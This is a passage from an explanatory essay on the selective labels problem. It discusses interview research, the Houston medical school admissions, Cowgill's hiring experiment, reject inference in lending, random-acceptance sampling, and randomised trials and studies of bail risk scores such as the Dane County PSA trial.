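An analyst who knows how strong each student's letters were can avoid the mistake by comparing students with similar letters. Among those with strong letters, 90% of high scorers finish, compared with 70% of low scorers. The analyst can't do this if the other strength was a good interview impression that nobody recorded. The heart patients with normal electrocardiograms were a similar case, because doctors had tested them only when something else looked wrong.

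### Why selectors come to trust their judgement

Selectors also see only part of the evidence. In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in their judgement when research keeps finding it poor. They looked at judgements that lead to a choice between actions, where the person later learns how the choice turned out. People struggle to look for evidence that would prove them wrong, and a selector who rejects someone rarely receives evidence that the rejection was a mistake.

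Suppose a manager hires 100 of 1,000 applicants but can't tell good ones from bad. If 60% of all applicants would do the job well, about 60 of those hired will succeed. If the company then trains its new staff and this raises the success rate to 85%, the manager will see 85 successes and 15 failures, which looks like a good record. But 85% of the 900 rejected applicants would also have succeeded with the same training, and the manager never sees this because they weren't hired.

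A selector may feel confident before seeing any results. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers also learned the student's earlier grades. Most of them made a second prediction about someone they had not met, using only background facts and earlier grades. The researchers had the actual grades of every student involved, so selection could not distort the results.

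Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, and predictions made without one had a correlation of 0.61. Earlier grades alone had a correlation of 0.65. Some interviewees secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through the interview and chose each answer by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in the question. Their interviewers predicted no worse than the others, and were just as likely to say that the interview had given them valuable information.

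The evidence that interviews did harm is weaker than the evidence that they didn't help. The first study involved only seven different sets of grades, and in a second study, interviews made almost no difference to accuracy.

### The medical school that had to admit 50 more students

In 1979, the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of interviews in which each faculty member could ask whatever they liked. Richard DeVaul and colleagues followed the students and published the results in 1987. According to Dana and colleagues, the initially rejected and initially accepted students did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honours by the end of medical school and one further year of training.

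The school trained people it had turned down and recorded how they did, which provides evidence that admission records lack. But the sample is small. According to the *Timeline* of McGovern Medical School, as the school is now called, state funding supported classes of 200 by 1979, so the comparison was probably between about 50 students and 150. With groups of that size, chance could plausibly explain even a doubling of the dropout rate, from 10% (15 of the 150) to 20% (10 of the 50).

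For a measure such as examination marks, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about a third of a standard deviation. Whether a study of this size would detect a link between interview ratings and marks depends partly on how much lower the second group's ratings were. Suppose they were 1.5 standard deviations lower on average. If the correlation between ratings and marks were 0.4, the second group's marks would be 0.6 standard deviations lower, and the study would detect the difference about 95% of the time. If the correlation were 0.2, it would do so a little less than half the time. The Houston result is therefore good evidence that the interviews were not a strong predictor, but they could still have been a weak one.

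The result is also about interviews, not admission standards in general. The school presumably picked the 50 with the best records among the rejected applicants who were still available. If their grades were better than those of the students admitted first, Dawes's argument applies again, and equal performance could mean that good grades made up for real weaknesses the interviewers noticed. But some of the strongest rejected applicants had probably accepted places elsewhere by then, which makes it more impressive that the rest kept up.

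### Interviewing candidates whom the screeners had rejected

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment in which a large multinational company interviewed applicants its recruiters would have rejected. The company was hiring software engineers in one location. Normally, a recruiter read each résumé and decided whether to offer an interview. The company made a job offer to everyone who passed the interview, with no fixed number of places.

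The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand earlier applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm used over a million facts about each application, mostly counts of the words on the résumé. The programmers did not try to correct for selective labels. They counted every past applicant without an offer as a failure, including those the company never interviewed.

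An algorithm trained this way can copy the recruiters' prejudices, but it may not if the recruiters apply them inconsistently. Suppose recruiters interview 500 of 1,000 applicants from elite colleges and 20% of those interviewed pass, while they interview 100 of 1,000 applicants from other colleges and 40% of those pass. The records show offers for 10% of the elite-college applicants and 4% of the others, so the algorithm will prefer elite colleges. If the recruiters are less consistent and interview 300 applicants from other colleges, with the same pass rate, the records show offers for 12% of the applicants from those colleges. The algorithm will then prefer them, even though the recruiters still favor applicants from elite colleges.

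Cowgill theorizes that inconsistency among human decision makers provides accidental experiments that an algorithm can learn from. The larger the bias, the less inconsistency is needed to expose it. In the example, recruiters would have to interview more than 250 people from the second group to change the algorithm's preference. If 80% of that group passed their interviews, interviewing more than 125 would be enough.

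The algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants over roughly a year and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly selected half of the 800 for an automatic interview and sent the rest to the recruiters as usual. Neither the recruiters nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the database made it look as though a recruiter had chosen every interviewee.

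In the half without the algorithm's help, about 50% of these candidates got an interview. In the half with it, about 80% did, and nearly all the others had withdrawn. The additional 30% are people the algorithm liked but the recruiters would have turned down. To find their success rate, Cowgill divided the difference in offers between the two halves by the difference in interviews, and got 37%. With 400 people in each half, that means about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers.

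These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. If the recruiters' rejections had contained useful private information, the candidates they rejected should have done worse. These candidates were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. Many had unusual backgrounds, with a degree from a less prestigious college, no earlier job or no referral. Interviewers rated them higher on leadership and cultural fit, which people often assume a computer can't judge, but no higher on general aptitude.

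Keeping the experiment secret was important. Recruiters agreed with the algorithm about 85% of the time (excluding candidates who withdrew) when they knew which candidates it had approved, compared with 60% when they didn't.

Cowgill's experiment supplies outcomes that D'Amour's small-loan company could not get, for people whom a model would accept and a human had refused. It provides no evidence about the roughly 39,000 applicants with low scores, some of whom both the algorithm and the recruiters may have been wrong to reject. Passing an interview is also a human judgement, and the Carnegie Mellon results are a reason not to put too much weight on it. The productivity figures are better evidence, although a good programmer may sometimes write less code. The March 2020 draft is unfinished and leaves blank the comparison with candidates whom only the recruiters chose, which a company choosing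 between the two methods would most want to see.

### Testing lenders' guesses about refused borrowers

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. A lender might assume that refused applicants would default as often as accepted applicants with the same score, or multiply that rate by a factor based on experience. A lender might also train a model on accepted applicants, use it to label refused applicants as likely to repay or default, and then retrain it on both groups. This adds no new information about refused applicants, so retraining the model mostly reinforces its original predictions.

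A lender can check its guess about how risky refused applicants are by lending to some of them. Suppose that accepted applicants in a certain range of credit scores default 8% of the time, and the lender assumes that refused applicants in the same range are 1.5 times as risky, which gives 12%. It then lends to 400 of these refused applicants, chosen at random, and 80 of them, or 20%, default. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the lender's guess was too low. The true factor, the Γ that a sensitivity analysis has to assume, is about 2.5.

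John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas published a test of this kind in 2003, using data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone who applied. They pretended that the lender had applied its usual cutoff, built a model from the applicants above it, and compared it with one built from all applicants. The two were almost equally accurate, which left little for reject inference to improve. A selection model like Heckman's sometimes helped slightly. Models trained only on the safest applicants did less well on the whole population, and testing them on other safe applicants, as a lender normally would, could greatly exaggerate their accuracy.

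Their main result is reassuring for a lender that follows a scoring rule, because the rule uses only recorded facts, but less so where loan officers overrule the score for reasons they don't write down.

### Accepting a small random share

Any institution could collect this evidence routinely by accepting a small random sample of the people it had decided to reject. Because the sample is random, it matches the rest of the rejected group on average, even on information that the decision-makers saw but the data doesn't record. Its outcomes can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened had the others been accepted. This method doesn't require assumptions about normal distributions or about more lenient decision-makers.

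The sample has to be large enough to settle the question at hand. To estimate a failure rate p with a margin of error of m in either direction, at the usual 95% confidence level, the institution must accept about

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

people. If p is around 20%, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 250 people, 3 points takes about 680, and 1 point takes more than 6,000. The total number of rejected people hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so the method is cheaper, relative to its size, for a large bank than for a small one. An institution that wants separate answers for several groups needs a sample this large from each.

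Many of the people accepted will do well, which reduces the cost of the experiment. Suppose the lender loses $3,000 on each default and earns $600 on each loan that is repaid. Its 80 defaults cost $240,000 and its 320 good loans earn $192,000, so the experiment costs $48,000. If only 10% had defaulted, the lender would have made $96,000 and found a profitable group of customers it had been turning away. It breaks even at a default rate of one in six, or 16.7%. The 400 loans are enough to rule out the original guess of 12%, but not to tell whether lending to this group loses money, since 16.7% is just inside the margin of error. About 680 loans would probably be enough to tell.

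Even a small sample can give a much narrower range than worst-case bounds. When the judge jailed the 300 defendants with a warning sign, an auditor could tell only that the overall failure rate was between 7% and 37%. If the court had released 30 of the 300 at random and 15 had missed their hearings, the range would be roughly 17% to 27%. Unlike the worst-case bounds, this range shrinks as the court hears more cases.

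The institution can give applicants below the bar different chances of acceptance. It might accept 20% of those just below the bar and 2% of those far below it, then reweight the results using these probabilities, which it knows because it set them. With equal chances, most of the failures would be among people far below the bar, so accepting fewer of them reduces the number of failures. If it accepts none of them, it can learn whether to move the bar slightly but not how the whole rejected group would have done.

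Selectors lose little by using a lottery to choose among applicants near the acceptance cutoff, because they can barely tell those applicants apart. The Houston school could have filled its last 20 places by lottery every year and had a much larger study within a decade.

A system that learns from its own decisions can keep a mistaken belief indefinitely unless it deliberately experiments. Suppose a lender makes its first five loans in a new neighbourhood, where the true default rate is 10%. There is about an 8% chance that two or more borrowers will default. If that happens, the lender may conclude that the neighbourhood is a bad risk and stop lending there, so it will never see the repayments that would correct the mistake. If it is too optimistic about a neighbourhood, it keeps lending and soon sees the defaults that correct its estimate.

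Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) argue that a firm that is hiring has to balance choosing from groups with proven records against choosing from under-represented groups to learn how good they are, and that ordinary hiring algorithms choose only on proven records. Their own résumé-screening algorithm also takes into account how much better than expected a candidate could turn out to be. For example, if a firm expects 20% of one group to succeed, give or take 2 points, and 18% of another, give or take 10, such a rule would favour the second group, because its success rate could be as high as 28%, compared with 22% for the first. This advantage shrinks as results come in and reduce the uncertainty.

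This wastes fewer places than a lottery, but the firm learns little about people it is confident of rejecting, and an auditor would also want to check whether that confidence is justified. Cowgill adds that adopting an algorithm can make the problem worse, because its consistent decisions end the accidental experiments that inconsistent recruiters provided. A company that automates its screening therefore has more need of deliberate experiments.

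### Limits in bail and medicine

A lender that accepts a bad risk mostly loses its own money, although a borrower who defaults is also hurt. Releasing a dangerous defendant, however, puts other people at risk who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. This is a strong reason to exclude from the experiment anyone whom a judge considers likely to commit a violent crime, even though the results would then not cover those defendants.

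The case against random release is weaker for people accused of minor offences whom a judge was close to releasing anyway. Of the 30 defendants in the example, 15 missed court, but the other 15 came to court and were spared a needless stay in jail. Chance already affects who is released, since the decision can depend on which judge is on duty.

In medicine, the equivalent is to test a random sample of patients whom doctors would have left untested. Patients can consent to this, which makes it easier to justify, but the test may be expensive or risky. If about 1% of low-risk patients have a blocked artery, estimating that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 patients. At $4,000 per stress test, this would cost about $6 million, and false alarms would lead a few healthy people to have an invasive procedure. A hospital would learn more per test, and have a better medical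 reason for testing, if it sampled untested patients whom a model rates as high-risk, like those in the emergency department study.

Such experiments are hardest to justify in decisions about life support. To learn whether doctors' prognoses are right, a hospital would have to keep treating some patients after the doctors and the family had agreed to stop. Those patients might not have wanted the treatment, and patients in a coma can't consent to it.

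## Randomised trials of advice to judges

Few courts would release defendants at random, but a court can randomise whether the judge sees a risk score. The judge still decides every case. The court still can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the trial can measure whether the score makes the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and apply the result to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

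### Why the missing outcomes cancel

Suppose a court's cases are randomly assigned to two groups, or arms. The judge sees a score in one arm but not the other. As before, let m be the share of all defendants who would fail if everyone were released, and F the share of all defendants who are released and fail. Let G be the share of all defendants who are released and behave. The subscript 1 marks the arm with the score, and 0 the arm without it.

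Mistaken acceptances are F₁ and F₀, and both are in the records. Mistaken rejections are the people who would have behaved if released, minus those who were released and did behave:

mistaken rejections with the score = (1 − m) − G₁

mistaken rejections without it = (1 − m) − G₀

Nobody knows m, but random assignment makes it the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it and leaves G₀ − G₁. The score therefore changes the total error rate by

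(F₁ − F₀) + (G₀ − G₁)

The records contain every term in this expression. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had to estimate m by extending a curve to full release because they wanted each judge's own error rate. A trial does not need m because it estimates only the difference between the arms.

In the example below, each arm has 1,000 defendants. The last four rows show the errors under two guesses about how many of them would behave if released.

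| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and failed (mistaken acceptances) | 140 | 130 |
| Released and behaved | 560 | 590 |
| Mistaken rejections, if 650 would behave | 90 | 60 |
| Total errors, if 650 would behave | 230 | 190 |
| Mistaken rejections, if 750 would behave | 190 | 160 |
| Total errors, if 750 would behave | 330 | 290 |

The score prevents 40 errors under either guess. Based on the records, between 590 and 860 people would behave, so the judge's error rate without the score is between 17% and 44%. We can therefore learn from the trial how much the score improves the judge's decisions, but almost nothing about how good the judge is.

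Comparing only the number of failures would not show whether the score reduced errors overall. Suppose the judge had instead become more cautious after seeing the score and released only 650 people, of whom 130 failed and 520 behaved. There would again be 10 fewer failures than without the score, but 40 more people would be rejected by mistake, so total errors would rise by 30.

A court might not consider the two errors equally bad. If a mistaken rejection is w times as bad as a mistaken acceptance, the change in harm is

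(F₁ − F₀) + w(G₀ − G₁)

For the frightened judge, this is −10 + 40w per 1,000 defendants, so the score does harm if a mistaken rejection is more than a quarter as bad as a mistaken acceptance.

The proof makes no assumption about how the judge decides or what private information the judge has. It requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and some of them behaved differently because of it. The proof also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not change how the judge decides another. This might fail if a judge saw enough scores to learn to guess the rest.

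### The trial in Dane County

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system that dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also adds a warning flag for violent crime. A second set of rules, reflecting local law and policy, turns the scores and flag into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, something like a coin flip determined whether the court official at a defendant's first hearing received a printout with the scores and the recommendation (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*).

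These officials, whom the county calls commissioners and the researchers call judges, chose between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before the defendant can go home. Acceptance here means a signature bond, and a mistaken rejection means requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. These categories don't correspond exactly to release and jail, because some people paid their bail and left, while some with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority wanted them held.

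Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The percentages here come from their October 2024 draft. The PSA recommendation can be calculated for every case, even when the judge never saw it.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
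| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it. Seeing the recommendation reduced this rate to 24.5%, a drop of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The share of defendants who received signature bonds was similar in the two arms, at about 75% and 74%.

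The researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy, either in total errors or in either kind separately. This was also true among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. The main analysis counted arrests for new crimes. The 2024 draft reports the same result for missed hearings and violent crimes.

But the interim data could not have shown much improvement. If the judge changed decisions only in the direction of the recommendation, the printout altered 5.6% of them, so total error could have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points. Assuming that about a quarter of the people released were arrested again, the raw counts give a margin of error of roughly 7 points, which should narrow somewhat after adjusting for defendants' recorded characteristics, as the researchers did. The result is good evidence that the printout did not greatly change the judge's accuracy, but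 it is weak evidence that the few changes it caused were no better than chance.

Two features of the trial cast doubt on the assumption that the score affected outcomes only through the judge's decision. The lawyers on both sides also received the printout, so a defence lawyer could have warned a client with a high score to be careful. The printout also recommended how closely to supervise people after release, which the analysis left out. If this led to better supervision and fewer arrests among people with signature bonds, the effect would look like better judgement in the calculation. Both problems would tend to make the score look more useful than it was, so they are unlikely to explain a finding of no improvement.

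### The final report

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. Commissioners again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crimes, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when the commissioner did not. An increase in bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

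These changes had no detectable effect on defendants. 28% of defendants in the arm with the printout were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other arm. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. These comparisons are based on what happened in each arm, so they need no correction for missing outcomes, but they measure the effects of the decisions rather than their accuracy.

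The researchers offer two explanations, which they call guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. This check also has a selective labels problem, because it includes only defendants who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept the most worrying high scorers in jail, the score would look less informative than it was.

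The other explanation is that the choice of bail had little effect on what defendants did. The researchers estimate that only about 5% would misbehave with a signature bond but not with, for example, low cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions would have prevented few crimes. The accuracy measure also has a weakness here, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, including people who would offend just as much after paying. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on how a person would behave under both options, but measuring that requires stronger assumptions.

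### Why decisions by the score alone can only be bounded

The trial had no third arm in which the PSA decided cases by itself, but the records can still narrow down how well it would have done. Where the PSA and the judge agreed, they make the same errors, so the comparison depends only on the cases where the PSA's recommendation was harsher or more lenient than the judge's decision.

In the arm without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records include how these people behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond.

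Suppose that 49 of the 195 were arrested for a new crime, which is about the average rate in the data. The PSA would then have wrongly required bail from the other 146. But it would also have corrected any mistaken rejections the judge made among the 89, so overall it would have made between 57 and 146 more mistaken rejections than the judge. It would have prevented 49 mistaken acceptances but added up to 89 new ones, so it could have made anywhere from 49 fewer mistaken acceptances than the judge to 40 more.

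The researchers used both arms of the trial to narrow the bounds and found the same pattern in the actual outcomes. The PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. The difference in mistaken acceptances was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

Whether the judge or the PSA is preferable depends on the weight w. In the example, the PSA's best case is 49 fewer mistaken acceptances and 57 more mistaken rejections, so the judge is certainly better if w is above 49/57, or 0.86. With the real data, after allowing for chance, the judge was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that, the comparison was inconclusive. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at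 which the PSA was clearly preferable.

Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary demand for $500 would therefore find no clear winner. The cut-off in the 2024 draft was similar for missed hearings, at 1.63, but only 0.35 for violent crime. The violent-crime figure is low partly because the analysis looks at one outcome at a time. Violent arrests are rare, so when only they count, nearly every cash bail looks like a mistake, including those meant to prevent a missed hearing. The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it, so this way of counting makes the PSA look worse relative to the judge.

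The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA, told it to act as a judge in Dane County, and asked for a decision with reasons. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge, overall and in every group they examined. They told the model to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the risks of release, but not how much weight to give each, so its strictness may reflect the prompt as much as its ability to predict. The result applies to that model with that prompt and isn't a guide to how current models would do.

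A court might still benefit from using the PSA in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for a simple rule for when to show it to the judge. The best rule was to show it only when the violence flag was on and the other two scores were fairly high. They estimate that following this rule would lower the total error rate by just 1 percentage point.

### Judges who overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overruled them. Every judge saw the algorithm's score. The data covered 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020, and cases were assigned to judges quasi-randomly. The judges released 83% of defendants. They jailed 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of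 those it recommended detaining.

To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge's decisions with releases based on the score at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of them (17%) miss court or are arrested. The researchers find the score cutoff at which 800 defendants would also be released, then estimate how many of that second group would have missed court or been arrested. If the estimate is 112 (14%), the judge's departures from the score's ranking added 24 such cases.

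The estimate has to include people with low scores whom judges jailed. As in the New York study of racial discrimination, the researchers fitted a line across judges and extended it to the point where everyone is released, but they did this separately for the people below each cutoff. This is safer than extending the line for all defendants, because many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score.

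Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among the people they released by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 90% figure is the same in the journal version.

This result depends heavily on the extrapolation. With no assumption about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and used worst-case bounds for everyone beyond that, the share was still at least 87%. Judges might also have had other aims, although the law required them to consider only misconduct. The results were similar for missed hearings alone, for new crimes alone, and when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost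 to society.

More surprisingly, 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on another estimate, that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if everyone were released, while 15.9% of those actually released did. Together these figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those released. If the true average were 16.7%, two standard errors higher, the rate for people in jail would be about 21%, and the judges as a group would have done better than random release.

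### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the score. They overruled it at least as often as their colleagues did, and they used the recorded facts in much the same way. They were also similar to their colleagues in experience, race, gender and political party. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though the margin of error is wide.

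The difference seems to come from how the judges used private information. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered helped them. The other judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as did the New York judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied.

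Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm ignored, so the researchers could check some of this private information directly. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. For defendants with the same score, they set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better judges, who more often required conditions such as drug treatment or supervision.

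The weaker judges also overreacted when a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges showed no such reaction. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

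These comparisons use a generous definition of a better judge. Each judge's results were noisy, so the researchers put judges in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the score. Some judges in that group probably did worse. After correcting for noise, the correlation between a judge's results in the first and second halves of the data was 0.64, which suggests that skill was fairly stable. But the researchers consider most individual estimates too imprecise to identify reliably which judges a court should trust to overrule the score.

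### Why the results differ from the New York simulations

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could greatly reduce missed hearings or the number of people in jail. In Dane County, giving judges a score made no detectable difference, and replacing the judge with the score would have been worse in some respects. The results differ partly because the studies addressed different questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge from whether judges decide better with its advice. The New York simulations and the study of overrides address the first question, while the main result in Dane County addresses the second.

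A simulation assumes that judges always follow the model, but advice helps only if they follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled their score in 18% of cases and mostly made things worse. In Dane County, the printout changed few decisions. Judges elsewhere have responded more strongly, though they were still far from always following the advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases; an earlier version of the paper put the increase at 50%.

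The comparison between the PSA alone and the Dane County judge is closer to the New York exercise, but it did not hold the release rate fixed. The New York model and the mid-Atlantic score both had to match the judges' release rates, whereas the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%. A stricter rule usually makes more mistaken rejections even if it ranks people better, so a higher cutoff for cash bail might have improved the PSA's results without any change to its scores.

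The PSA may also have been a worse predictor than the New York model, which used a flexible method and hundreds of thousands of local cases. The PSA adds up points for a few facts and uses the same points everywhere. The flexible method is probably not the main reason for any difference in accuracy. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues tried a model like New York's, and it lowered misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points compared with the simple score that the judges saw. But the city had built that score from its own defendants and updated it several times. The PSA's designers wanted a tool that would work in any American jurisdiction, and it may have fitted Dane County badly.

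The judges may differ too. If one judge in ten can beat a good score, a single county could easily have officials who beat a mediocre score. Dane County is also the only one of the three places whose main result does not depend on an estimate of how people in jail would have behaved if released.

Trials like this are still rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the one in Dane County as the first to test such a tool on real judicial decisions. They also cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk assessments were associated with slightly less imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies, however, had a serious risk of bias. The Harvard group that ran the Dane County trial is running others elsewhere, which should help show whether its result was due to the PSA, the county or the limited influence of bail.
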